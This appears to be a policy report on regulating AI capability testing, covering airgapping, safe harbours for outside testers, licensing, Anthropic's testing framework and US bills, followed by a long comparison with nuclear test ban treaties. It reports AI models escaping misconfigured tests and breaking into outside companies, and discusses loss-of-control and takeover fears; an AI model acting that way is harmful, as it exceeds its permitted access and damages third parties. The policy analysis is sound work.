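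Isolation also makes tests less informative. Claims Journal's *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (2026) reports that some security experts want to give certain models controlled access to realistic online environments, including the internet. One of them, Dan Lahav, heads Irregular, a testing company whose misconfigured tests had let models online. He argues that testers can measure a model's abilities only by getting as close as possible to the real threat. This is a fair point about measurement, but it conflicts with the scientists' call for airgapping. A compromise would be to start every model in isolation and later connect it only to systems whose owners have agreed. OpenAI's plan to alert its safety staff to worrying behaviour within 30 minutes would be a poor substitute, because a hacking model can do a lot of damage in that time.

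### What the public would lose

Restricting who may test models means that fewer people will know what the models can do. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, argue that foreign adversaries would find the flaws anyway, while everyone else would remain unaware of them. Evaluations are also politically useful, because a demonstration in a closed environment can convince a sceptical lawmaker of a danger before an accident happens. After the escapes of 2026, the US government chose more testing and finalised a voluntary framework for tests of hacking ability, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*.

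Supporters of restriction can reply that licensed testers would keep working and report to a regulator. That answers the objection only if the regulator publishes what it learns. A government that can choose the testers may also do so for reasons unrelated to safety, as the White House's request about the British institute suggests.

A licence would probably also favour the largest developers, which always have access to their own models and can afford secure buildings and lawyers. Klyman and colleagues point out that much of the research on AI systems comes from laboratories with direct connections to the companies they assess. If a law kept out other researchers but let companies test their own models, the public would have to rely even more on what companies report about themselves.

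Better facilities could reduce this disadvantage. *Take SCIFs, it's dangerous to go alone* proposes doing sensitive research and audits in secure rooms modelled on those the US government uses for classified information. An auditor would work on a laptop with a screen and keyboard but no USB port or printer, so copying anything out would be slow and error-prone. According to the paper, such rooms could also widen academics' access to frontier models. But someone would have to pay for the rooms and decide who could use them.

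### Prior restraint on speech

In the United States, some restrictions on testing might violate the First Amendment's protection of free speech. A prior restraint is a government measure that stops speech before it happens. Mark and Scher distinguish a classic prior restraint, such as a ban on publishing certain research, from an administrative one, which requires people to go through an approval procedure. Courts presume that a classic prior restraint is unconstitutional unless the government can show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. They are more willing to accept an administrative one if the procedure has proper safeguards.

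The closest precedent concerns encryption. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein challenged a rule that required a government licence to export encryption software, arguing that it prevented him from teaching his algorithm or presenting it at conferences. A federal district court agreed in 1996 that the software was speech. The appeals court declined to extend this to object code, the form of a program that only a machine reads. The case never reached the Supreme Court and is not binding, so the question remains open.

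Mark and Scher apply these distinctions to model releases and research, but their reasoning suggests how courts might treat limits on testing. A ban on publishing test results would look like a classic prior restraint. The government might be able to defend a ban on publishing a working virus protocol, but could hardly defend one on publishing a test score. A licence for testers would look more like an administrative restraint, although a researcher could argue that asking a model questions is a form of inquiry protected by the First Amendment. A rule that testers must disconnect their machines from the internet, which is the proposal with the most scientific support, regulates conduct and seems the easiest to defend in court.

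### The campaign to protect outside testers

The First Amendment restrains only the government, and companies already restrict outside tests through their terms of service. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre want the law to weaken these private restrictions. They report that leading companies' terms prohibit research into the safety of their models, so a researcher who tries to get past a model's safeguards risks losing their account or facing legal action. In March 2024 more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for a safe harbour, a promise not to punish research that follows set rules. Researchers who look for security flaws in ordinary software already have such protections.

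The proposal would have Congress extend a planned safe harbour for social media research to AI services. It would also widen a Defense Department bug bounty, which pays people for reporting flaws, to cover unsafe behaviour by models. Several companies had indicated that they would not change their practices until the government forced them to.

Klyman and colleagues answer the worry about danger by asserting that safety testing adds no safety risks. After the 2026 escapes, this is too strong as a general claim. It is more plausible for the tests they mainly have in mind, in which an outsider uses a released model through the company's service with its safeguards in place. Such a tester can do little that a malicious customer couldn't. Their safe harbour would also protect only research that follows strict good-faith rules, which could require containment.

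The campaign therefore disagrees little with the 400 scientists. It conflicts much more with licensing, which would exclude everyone without a licence, whereas a safe harbour is open to anyone who follows the rules. The Federation of American Scientists, which published the safe-harbour proposal, has since published a plan for a clearinghouse that would accredit AI evaluators and help assign them to audits. Such accreditation could determine who gets access to unreleased models with their safeguards removed, while anyone could still test the versions on sale.

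## The case for requiring tests and restricting release

Most proposals for regulating AI call for more testing. Developers often don't know what a model can do until they test it, and nobody can design safeguards against an unknown ability. So developers should be required to test for dangerous abilities, and the results should determine who may use the model and with what safeguards.

Shevlane and colleagues set out an early version of this plan in 2023. They focused on harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. As a rule of thumb, they would treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause such harm, assuming someone misuses it or it pursues goals its developer did not intend. The developer would then need very strong safeguards before deploying it. *Coordinated Pausing* proposed what should happen after a model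 fails a test. Its developer would pause certain research and development, other developers would hear of the result and pause related work, and they would put precautions in place before resuming.

Lawmakers mostly began with a weaker requirement, that companies publish their safety procedures and test results. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, argues that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the risks would take or how best to test for them, so binding rules might have created pointless paperwork and missed the real dangers. By June 2026 he thought the risks were definite enough for the government to require tests and block releases. A cap on training computation can't wait for evidence of specific risks, because it has to apply before the dangerous model exists. But waiting is safe only if the first clear evidence of danger is not itself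 a disaster.

### From a threshold to a decision

A law of this kind needs a threshold that determines which models developers must test, a test, a way of judging the result, and a consequence. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the company's summary of the framework it proposed in June 2026, includes all four.

A developer would have to test any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP if the developer also earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion on AI research and development. The tests would cover four risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of human control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. The developer would publish the results and have at least one qualified outside evaluator review them. If the model posed a significant risk of catastrophe, the government could block its deployment or deter it with fines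 that are tied to the company's worldwide revenue and rise with repeated violations.

MIRI's draft treaty would ban training runs above a tenth of Anthropic's threshold, so a harmless model over that limit would never be made unless officials granted an exception. Exceeding Anthropic's threshold would only delay the model's sale by some weeks for testing. A law that requires tests can therefore cover many harmless models with only a modest burden on developers, which is a large part of its appeal.

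Like MIRI's limit, the threshold becomes less useful as algorithms improve. The revenue and spending conditions also mean that a small company could train a dangerous model without being required to test it.

Whether a model passes can also depend on how the company plans to release it. Suppose a regulator decides that a public model may not let an unskilled user break into a typical small business's network in more than 5 per cent of attempts. With one model's help, such a user succeeds in 30 per cent of attempts when its safeguards are off and 2 per cent when they are on. The company could offer the model through its own service, where the safeguards stay in place, but it could not publish the weights, because anyone who downloaded them could remove the safeguards.

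Amodei compares this system to how the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft. A government agency could do the testing, or private organisations that the government authorises and inspects. The comparison makes the proposal seem less radical, because few people think airlines should decide whether a new aircraft is safe. But an AI company may use a model for its own work long before selling it, whereas an untested aircraft can stay on the ground.

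### How testing changed the release of Mythos Preview

Claude Mythos Preview is a well-known case of testing that led to a restricted release. Anthropic reports that the model found thousands of high-severity vulnerabilities (flaws an attacker could exploit), including some in every major operating system and web browser. When Anthropic announced the model in April 2026, it gave access only to a limited group of organisations, including makers of widely used software, so that they could find and repair flaws first.

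If Anthropic had released the model without looking for this ability, attackers and defenders would have received the same tool on the same day. Attackers need only one unfixed flaw, while defenders have to write a fix, check it and persuade people to install it. Restricting access gave defenders a head start on that work.

The head start can't last long. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Amodei as writing that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But repaired software flaws stay repaired, so even a few months have lasting value. Delaying the release of a model that can help design viruses gains less unless governments use the time to build defences. Anthropic's framework recommends screening orders for synthetic genes, monitoring for new outbreaks and stockpiling protective equipment, all of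 which take longer to put in place than a software update.

Anthropic chose the tests, interpreted the results and decided on the restriction itself. It also has a commercial interest in people thinking its models are powerful, although the organisations whose software had the flaws could check them. A competitor with a similar model could have released it to everyone. Amodei treats Mythos Preview as the turning point that justifies binding rules, and the case supports him, since testing was useful only because a company was willing to act on the result.

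### Bills that would require testing

US Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. According to Reason (2025), the bill would require developers of advanced models to give the Energy Department all relevant information about them for testing and approval before deployment. This is stricter than Anthropic's framework, which would let developers release a tested model unless officials step in.

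The department has some of the world's most capable supercomputers and long experience of national security research. But Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* predicts objections to putting an energy agency in charge of market approvals. It also quotes an expert named Ho, whose work with two colleagues found that testing before deployment cannot identify every risk. Ho also wants a system for reporting harm after release, like those regulators have for the side effects of medicines. The bill provides only for annual updates to Congress.

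The Great American AI Act relies on auditors more than on approvals. According to the Institute for Law & AI, the bill would authorise $100 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests AI models. CAISI would oversee independent organisations that regularly audit the leading developers. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* describes a discussion draft that includes the same kind of auditors. The draft would require developers with more than $500 million in revenue to publish safety reports before deploying new models. If publication were the only requirement, a company could report a danger and deploy the model anyway.

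Federal bills also face a dispute over whether they should override state laws. The Washington Examiner quotes Republican congressman Chip Roy calling this a "non-starter". Anthropic opposes overriding state laws unless the federal law is at least as strong as its own framework.

On 4 December 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on extreme risks from technology, published a stricter proposal, the *AI Threat Prevention Act*. It would require independent safety testing before anyone uses or deploys the systems it covers, and would ban the most dangerous ones. Because the requirement covers use as well as deployment, a company might need to have a new model tested before running it on its own servers. Under the ban, better safeguards would not make every system lawful.

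Anthropic's position may have narrowed since June. Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) reported in October that the company had given lawmakers a draft bill that limited government action to imminent, catastrophic risks. Critics objected that this would let technology firms decide how many deaths were acceptable. If the report is accurate, the word "imminent" could be a serious obstacle, because a test can show that a model would help someone make a virus but not that anyone is about to make one. A court might therefore conclude that even a very bad test result did not meet the standard.

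### Amodei's ladder of agreements

By summer 2026 some supporters of testing had started to worry that models were improving too fast for tests and safeguards to keep up. In July employees of competing companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to help build tools that could slow AI development if necessary. Fortune (2026) named Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta among the signatories.

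In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and called for a slowdown, because AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI and because OpenAI's models had attacked outside companies during a test. He wanted companies to admit outside evaluators, democratic countries to coordinate on safety standards and the pace of progress, and the United States to seek agreements with China and other authoritarian states. He did not want to halt training. He thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones, but that an extra year or two would be far more useful now.

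ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) summarises the increasingly difficult agreements with authoritarian states that Amodei described. The easiest would ban narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. A harder agreement would require countries to test models before release for risks such as cyberattacks, perhaps through a global standards body. A "speed limit" on models that can develop better versions of themselves would be harder still, and a full pause would be the hardest.

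Only the agreement on testing before release makes release depend on tests. A ban on biological weapons restricts what people do with a model, and a speed limit restricts how fast developers build the next one. Amodei compares the speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped missile numbers but let each side keep its deterrent. He thinks a country would give up little strategic advantage by going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast." But inspectors can count missiles, whereas two governments would first have to agree on how to measure the speed of AI research, much of which takes place on companies' own computers.

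The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, urged the United States and China to discuss a slowdown at a meeting planned for September, but warned against expecting a treaty. The White House did set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei (2026) welcomed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. A hotline helps governments respond to incidents but prohibits nothing, so it falls short of even the easiest agreement on the ladder.

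At home, President Trump resisted the calls for a slowdown. On 29 September he published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). It includes commitments on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. The accord is voluntary, but Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to make it binding. Even a binding accord would not necessarily slow development, because a company can pass an audit while developing models as fast as before.

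Amodei's November essay therefore returned to domestic law. It proposed five principles: risk assessment, testing and auditing, evaluators placed inside companies, speed limits to prevent full self-improvement, and pacing the most advanced development. He called a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. On 6 December, AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does too* (2026) reported that Amodei still opposed a pause by the United States alone and thought China very unlikely to join a global one, but wrote that "we should try". The emphasis is slightly different, but the two statements are easier to reconcile if his main objection is to pausing while a rival continues.

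### Harm before release

A rule that applies at release may come too late, because a model can do harm as soon as it exists. Someone could steal it, its developer could use it recklessly, or it could escape during a test. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that they also broke into Modal Labs that month. A ban on release could not have prevented this. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the incident forced the company to pause its training.

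Amodei thinks it would be a mistake to dismiss the incident just because the damage was small. He worries that within six to twelve months, a group of AI agents with similar goals and greater abilities could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Shevlane and colleagues wanted tests to prevent harm on that scale.

Supporters of testing answer the worry about theft with security rules. Anthropic's framework would require developers to protect their weights and the whole environment in which they build models from both insiders and outside attackers. Lotz reports that the company has since delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure the weights and improve the model's alignment. Amodei emphasised that no security incident had prompted the delay. The precaution was sensible, but in taking it Anthropic conceded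 much of the objection, since it decided that a model could be too dangerous to start training before the company was ready to guard it.

Internal use is harder to control with a rule about release. Automated AI research is one of the four risks in Anthropic's framework, but if a regulator blocked a model's release, the company could still use it to build a more capable successor. Anthropic has adopted an experimental 14-day wait between training a model that advances the frontier and using it for research to improve later models. Amodei calls this a small first step. Two weeks may be long enough to run tests, but the wait does little if the company has not decided beforehand which results would extend it.

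A more general reply is to test earlier and more often, as Shevlane and colleagues recommended.

| When testing takes place | What testers can examine | What a bad result could lead to |
|---|---|---|
| Before a large training run | Earlier models and small experimental ones | A delay, a smaller run or different training methods |
| During the run | The unfinished model | A pause while researchers find the cause |
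| Before internal use | The finished model | Limits on what staff may use it for |
| Before release | The finished model and its safeguards | Stronger safeguards, fewer users or no release |
| After release | Incidents, new uses and updates to the model | New safeguards or withdrawal |

Testing earlier leaves less time for a dangerous model to do harm unnoticed, but it also gives testers less to examine. Before a training run, they can only study weaker models and predict what the larger one will do. These predictions often fail, which is why models need to be tested. Testing during training helps, although a model can still gain an ability between tests.

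### Where supporters of testing and of training limits agree

The two camps disagree less than the labels "limit training" and "limit release" suggest. Both want to act before the public gets a dangerous model, both use training computation to decide which developers to watch, and both want evaluations. Shevlane and colleagues say the first line of defence is to avoid training sufficiently dangerous models, and suggest that a regulator might eventually have to approve risky runs. MIRI's draft would let officials approve some runs above its limit.

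A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders combines the two approaches. According to his office's *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary*, the bill would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency has clear rules and a process for reviewing models. The agency would then monitor the most advanced systems for dangerous capabilities at every stage and enforce a permanent ban on superintelligence. Anthropic's framework, by contrast, would let developers keep training models while the government built the testing system.

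Some fixed limits are also worth keeping because they leave officials less discretion than judging whether a model is safe enough. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* considers a regime based on assessed risk ideal if officials run it well, because it would reward developers for choosing safer methods and let them advance when they had strong evidence of safety. But the judgement is subjective, so the regime would be less robust to a malicious or incompetent government than a limit on computation.

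The deepest disagreement is over whether any test could justify building a much more capable model. Scher and colleagues think nobody knows how to build superintelligence safely, so a good score would not reassure them. Amodei believes developers can build AI safely and that Anthropic would stop if it came to think otherwise. But he wrote in June that the most powerful systems might soon resemble nuclear materials more than aircraft, and that governments might then need harsher measures than mandatory testing.

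## What nuclear test bans stopped and what they did not

Supporters of a cap on training runs cite the nuclear test treaties as a precedent. Governments concluded four main treaties between 1963 and 1996, and the nuclear powers kept developing new warheads for most of that period. The treaties made some kinds of weapons progress harder and left others unaffected, and one treaty did more for public health than for disarmament.

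### Four treaties and 2,056 explosions

The Partial Test Ban Treaty banned nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed it on 5 August 1963, and it entered into force on 10 October, according to NTI's *Partial Test Ban Treaty* (1963). It did not ban underground tests, because the two sides could not agree on inspections. Those tests were not allowed to spread radioactive debris beyond the testing state's borders, according to Atomic Archive's *Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963)*. France and China did not sign, and they continued testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980 respectively.

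The next two treaties limited the size of explosions. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 banned American and Soviet underground weapons tests above 150 kilotonnes, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. The Peaceful Nuclear Explosions Treaty of 1976 set the same limit for single explosions outside the test sites, such as those for excavation, so that neither country could disguise a large weapons test as a construction project. It allowed groups of explosions totalling up to 1,500 kilotonnes. Neither country ratified the treaties for many years, but both announced in 1976 that they would observe the 150-kilotonne limit on weapons tests, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Both treaties entered into force in December 1990, after negotiators agreed on stricter verification.

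The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) of 1996 bans all nuclear explosions, whatever their size, place or purpose. Hall (2026) recounts in *30 years later* that negotiations began in January 1994 at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, which takes decisions by consensus, and ended in August 1996 without one because India refused to agree. Supporters then took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it, and the treaty opened for signature on 24 September.

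*The Nuclear Testing Tally*, from the Arms Control Association, gives worldwide test counts around each change. The middle row uses 1976, when the two countries began to observe the 150-kilotonne limit.

| Change | Tests in the year before | Tests in the year after | Yearly average, ten years before | Yearly average, ten years after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1963: only underground tests allowed | 178 | 60 | 51 | 63 |
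| 1976: no tests above 150 kilotonnes | 44 | 54 | 61 | 50 |
| 1996: no nuclear explosions | 7 | 0 | 19 | 0.5 |

Averaged over ten years, nuclear testing increased after the 1963 treaty, and about 70 per cent of all nuclear tests have taken place since the end of that year. *On the Threshold Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76* (2007), by a participant in the later talks, also describes underground testing as intensive in the years after the treaty. Single-year figures make the treaty look like a great success because 1962 was the busiest year of testing on record. The three signatories had observed a moratorium from November 1958 to September 1961 and then tested intensively, according to the Acronym Institute's *Estimated number of nuclear explosions, 16 July 1945*. The Soviet Union alone carried out 59 tests in 1961.

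The 1963 treaty achieved little as an arms control measure. It did much better on another aim stated in its preamble, reproduced in the National Archives' *Test Ban Treaty*, which was to end radioactive contamination of the environment. The three signatories moved their tests underground, where most of the radioactivity stayed, although some explosions leaked. A treaty that moves tests somewhere safer can be worth having even if it doesn't slow weapons development.

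### How designers worked within the 150-kilotonne limit

The limit on yield had no obvious effect on how often the two superpowers tested. Together they carried out 41 tests in 1973, 41 in 1976 and 50 in 1978. The ten-year average fell mostly at the end of the period, when the Soviet Union under Mikhail Gorbachev stopped testing for a year and a half.

The Reagan Vision's *Threshold Test Ban Treaty (TTBT)* credits the limit with reducing the explosive force of new warheads. This is probably true of the largest ones, since neither country could any longer test a multi-megatonne bomb at full power. But both already had reasons to build smaller warheads. The yield needed to destroy a hardened target, such as a missile silo, grows roughly with the cube of the distance by which the missile misses. Halving that distance from 400 metres to 200 cuts the required yield to an eighth, so a 125-kilotonne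 warhead can replace a 1,000-kilotonne one. Better guidance was reducing yields anyway at about the time the limit took effect.

The 150-kilotonne limit on tests also did not prevent new warheads with higher yields. The American W88, a warhead for submarine missiles that entered service around 1990, has an estimated yield of more than 400 kilotonnes. Designers can test such a warhead at reduced power and calculate how it will behave at full power. They need an explosion mainly to check the part that is hardest to predict, which releases much less than 150 kilotonnes. A cap on test size is a weak constraint if designers can learn most of what they need from a small test.

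### Weapons that need no test and weapons that do

A country can build a simple nuclear bomb without testing it. The Hiroshima bomb, which its designers never tested, fired one piece of enriched uranium down a gun barrel into another. Together, the pieces were large enough to sustain a chain reaction, and the designers could check the gun without a nuclear explosion. South Africa later built six bombs on the same principle and announced no tests. Most experts believe that Israel has nuclear weapons, though it has never acknowledged testing one. The Arms Control Association mentions strong evidence that a flash over the South Atlantic in 1979 was an Israeli test, carried out with South African help, but no government has officially confirmed it.

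For a country that wants only a few crude bombs, the main obstacle is getting enriched uranium or plutonium. Other rules, such as inspections of nuclear plants, have to restrict access to these materials, because a test ban does not.

Compact thermonuclear weapons are much harder to build without tests. In such a weapon, a small fission bomb called the primary goes off first, and its radiation compresses a separate package of fusion fuel, the secondary. To make the weapon light enough for a missile, designers use very little plutonium in the primary and inject a few grams of hydrogen gas into it. The gas fuses as the plutonium begins to explode, releasing neutrons that strengthen the explosion. If this boost falls short, the primary may be too weak to set off the secondary, and a weapon designed for hundreds of kilotonnes may yield only a few.

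These steps happen within about a millionth of a second, at temperatures of many millions of degrees, and early designers could not calculate them reliably. The Bravo test exceeded its predicted yield partly because its designers assumed one form of lithium in the fuel would contribute almost nothing. A laboratory could not have produced the conditions that exposed the mistake.

American weapon designers relied heavily on test explosions. Their first full thermonuclear device, tested in November 1952, weighed more than 70 tonnes with its refrigeration equipment. The United States carried out 162 tests from 1953 to 1958, though not all of them to make warheads smaller, and in 1960 it put a warhead of roughly 330 kilograms on a submarine missile. Fetter's estimate of six or more tests for a new design describes a later period, when American designers already knew a great deal, so a country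 starting out could well need more.

North Korea followed a similar path on a smaller scale. Outside estimates put the yield of its first test, in 2006, below one kilotonne, and that of its sixth, in 2017, above 100. India stopped sooner. In 1998 it tested what it described as a thermonuclear device, and it has observed a moratorium since. K. Santhanam, a senior scientist on the project, claimed in 2009 that the device had fallen well short of its intended yield. The Indian government disputes this, and another test could settle the matter. The moratorium seems to have held back a weapon, or at least the confidence of the people who might have to rely on it.

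### Keeping an arsenal without explosions

The United States has not tested a nuclear weapon since 1992, so its weapons laboratories have had to look after ageing warheads in other ways. Each year, engineers take some warheads apart and check them for cracks, corrosion and other defects. They test the non-nuclear parts, such as batteries and detonators, and replace what has worn out. They also use large lasers to study fusion in tiny capsules and supercomputers to simulate whole explosions.

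They also carry out subcritical experiments, which use conventional explosives to compress real plutonium without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction. Suppose each atom that splits causes, on average, k more to split. Subcritical experiments keep k below 1, so the reaction dies out. One initial fission then leads to 1 + k + k² + …, or 1 / (1 − k), fissions in all, which is only 10 at k = 0.9. If k is 2, the number of fissions doubles at each step, and after 80 steps it is about 10^24, enough to split roughly half a kilogram of uranium.

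The CTBT does not define an explosion, but *Preserving the Moratorium on Explosive Nuclear Weapons Testing* (Rusten, 2026) reports that its negotiators agreed it prohibits any self-sustaining, supercritical chain reaction. In a supercritical reaction, each fission causes more than one further fission on average. Subcritical experiments are therefore legal, and they let designers measure how plutonium behaves under pressure. Designers still can't observe the later stages of an explosion this way, including the boost and the burning of the secondary, so they have to rely on simulations for those.

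According to Rusten, the US energy and defense secretaries have certified each year since 1996 that the country does not need to resume explosive tests. These officials have an interest in defending their programme, but they would also be to blame if the warheads failed, and governments of both parties have reached the same conclusion. The certifications are more believable because Fetter found that test explosions had almost never revealed an unsuspected fault in a stockpiled weapon. If engineers rarely learned about ageing from explosions, they lost little information about it when the explosions stopped.

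Around the end of 2019, the United States even fielded a modified warhead, the W76-2, without an explosive test. It is a version of an existing submarine warhead with a much lower yield. Designers could do this because they were changing a weapon they had already tested thoroughly. A completely new design would be riskier. The Arms Control Association's *Reinforcing the Prohibition on Nuclear Explosive Testing and the CTBT* (2026), a joint statement by campaigners, therefore makes a fair claim that the ban "impedes" new and more advanced designs, which is more careful than claiming that the ban prevents them.

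### Why a ban favours countries that tested first

Designers check computer simulations against records of past tests, because a simulation is useful only if its results match a real explosion. The United States has records from more than a thousand tests, the Soviet Union carried out 715, and France carried out 210. Britain and China carried out 45 each, although Britain tested jointly with the United States from 1962 and so had access to American experience. India has carried out three, by the tally's counting method, and Pakistan two.

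A supercomputer is a much better substitute for nuclear testing for the United States than for Pakistan. Pakistan could buy the same machine, but it would have few measurements from its own explosions to correct errors in its simulations. A ban that applies equally to every country therefore preserves the lead of those that had done most of their learning before it began.

India made this complaint during the negotiations, arguing that the treaty would let the established nuclear powers keep refining their weapons through simulation and laboratory experiments, without any timetable for giving them up. India then tested in May 1998, less than two years after refusing to sign, and Pakistan followed within weeks. France and China's behaviour before the treaty also fits the complaint. Hall reports that both announced during the talks that they needed more tests first. France carried out five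 in 1995 and one in January 1996, China carried out two in each of those years, and both accepted the ban after getting the data they wanted.

By the same reasoning, the leading nuclear powers would lose more than they gained by returning to testing. The experts Losey (2025) consulted in *Experts* agreed that if the United States resumed full tests, other countries would follow and get a chance to catch up. Rusten thinks that the United States and Russia would have the most to lose, and that China would arguably gain much more than either. This is a good argument for American restraint, but it also shows how much China gives up under the ban.

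Countries without nuclear weapons also benefited from a test ban. In 1995 they agreed to extend the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty indefinitely, and the promise of a test ban by 1996 was an important part of that agreement. They had already given up nuclear weapons under the treaty, so a test ban added little to their obligations. It also made it harder for the nuclear powers to pull further ahead. The countries most likely to resent the ban are those that have some weapons but lack the test records to improve them with confidence.

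It is harder to say how much of the halt the 1996 treaty caused. The Soviet Union's last test was in 1990, Britain's in 1991 and the United States' in 1992, before formal negotiations had started. The Cold War was over, and these countries had less use for new designs. But the halt has lasted thirty years, even when relations among the great powers were very bad. Only ten tests have taken place since the treaty opened for signature, all by India, Pakistan and North Korea, which have not signed it. China's restraint is the best evidence that the ban has had an effect, because China had conducted few tests and had good military reasons to conduct more. That evidence is weaker if China secretly tested in 2020, as the United States now alleges and China denies.

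### A moratorium under strain

All of this restraint rests on a treaty that is not in force. The CTBT takes effect only when 44 named countries have ratified it, and nine of them have not: China, Egypt, India, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia and the United States. The negotiators set this requirement so that every country with serious nuclear technology would take part, but it gave each of the 44 a veto over the treaty's entry into force. The treaty had 188 signatures by October 2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026). Signatories have a legal duty not to defeat the treaty's purpose in the meantime, but India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed and have no such duty.

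Russia ratified the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 2000, but President Putin signed a law withdrawing the ratification in November 2023. Russian officials justified this as a way to "maintain parity" with the United States, which has signed the treaty but never ratified it. They also promised to keep to the testing moratorium as long as the United States did, so the withdrawal changed Russia's legal position more than its conduct.

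President Trump made a more alarming statement on 29 October 2025, when he announced on social media that he had told the Department of War to begin nuclear weapons tests "on an equal basis" with those of other countries. His meaning was unclear. Lewis and Stein (2025) pointed out in *A Return to Nuclear Testing* that the department doesn't test nuclear weapons, while the Energy Department routinely tests them without nuclear explosions. Putin had also just announced trials of a nuclear-powered cruise missile and a nuclear-powered torpedo, so Trump may have meant missiles rather than warheads. Within days the energy secretary explained that the tests would not include nuclear explosions. Putin nevertheless ordered his military to prepare options for resuming tests, and his spokesman repeated that Russia would test only if the United States did.

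The same week, the United States voted for the first time against the annual UN resolution in support of the treaty. In its *Explanation of vote* (2025), the US government wrote that it was not pursuing ratification and so could not support calls for it. The resolution passed the General Assembly by 176 votes to one, with three abstentions, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025). Russia and China had both voted in favour in committee. The United States, which has conducted more nuclear tests than any other country, cast the only opposing vote, though this had no legal effect.

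No country had openly resumed testing by October 2026, although the Arms Control Association still considered the American threat to resume serious. NNSA (2026), the agency responsible for American warheads, announced that the US government had set off conventional explosives underground in Nevada on 30 September to improve its ability to detect small nuclear tests. Russia had raised questions about similar American experiments in 2023 and 2024. Even research meant to support a test ban can make a rival suspicious when it takes place at an old test site. A week after the Nevada explosion, *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (Atwood and Winkie, 2026) reported that the Trump administration was pressing China to agree to mutual visits. Rusten had recommended such openness at test sites in February, along with renewed pledges not to test.

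The moratorium of 1958 to 1961 is a discouraging precedent, since the most intense testing in history followed it. But in 1961 both superpowers still had much to learn from explosions. Today they have computers and decades of test records, so resuming tests would mostly help their rivals learn.

### A test ban meant to prevent debris

Countries have also begun to restrict tests of direct-ascent anti-satellite missiles, which fly up from the ground and destroy satellites by hitting them. The United States, Russia, China and India have each destroyed one of their own satellites this way. China's 2007 test left more than 3,000 pieces of debris large enough to track, and Russia's November 2021 test left more than 1,500. Fragments in orbit travel at several kilometres a second and can wreck any satellite they hit, including those of the country that carried out the test.

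In April 2022 the United States pledged not to carry out destructive tests of anti-satellite missiles, and more than thirty other countries have made the same pledge. In December 2022 the UN General Assembly endorsed the idea by 155 votes to nine. Russia and China voted against it and India abstained. The pledge does not cover these three countries, which are three of the four that have carried out such tests.

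The pledge covers only destructive tests. A country may keep its missiles, build more of them and practise by firing at an empty point in space or past a satellite. Missile-defence trials give engineers much of the same experience, and the United States destroyed a satellite in 2008 with an interceptor built for missile defence. These gaps are serious for an opponent of anti-satellite weapons, but the pledge's main aim is to keep debris out of orbit, and a near miss creates none. Good substitutes also make the pledge easier to accept, since a military that can practise without destroying anything gives up very little.

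A test ban constrains a capability only if the capability depends on those tests and nothing else can replace them. A ban would therefore constrain a new nuclear power that wants a compact thermonuclear warhead, but not a country content with a uranium gun bomb or one that has already run a thousand tests and wants to keep its old warheads working.

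## Whether an untested AI model is less dangerous

A government that has never exploded its thermonuclear design can't be sure the weapon will work, so it may hesitate to rely on it. One could argue similarly that if nobody checks whether an AI model can break into networks or help make a virus, nobody will know that it can, and perhaps nobody will try. The opposing view is that any such ability is present as soon as training ends, whether or not anyone tests for it.

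### Who would rely on an untried model

The comparison with nuclear weapons works best for armies. A commander who plans an operation around a model needs to know how often it fails, because a failed attack may alert the enemy. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), both at MIRI, argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that as long as models are no better than human experts, skilled attackers in general may find it easier to do the job themselves than to spend months bringing out what a model can do. They expect this to change if models exceed human abilities or make attacks much cheaper.

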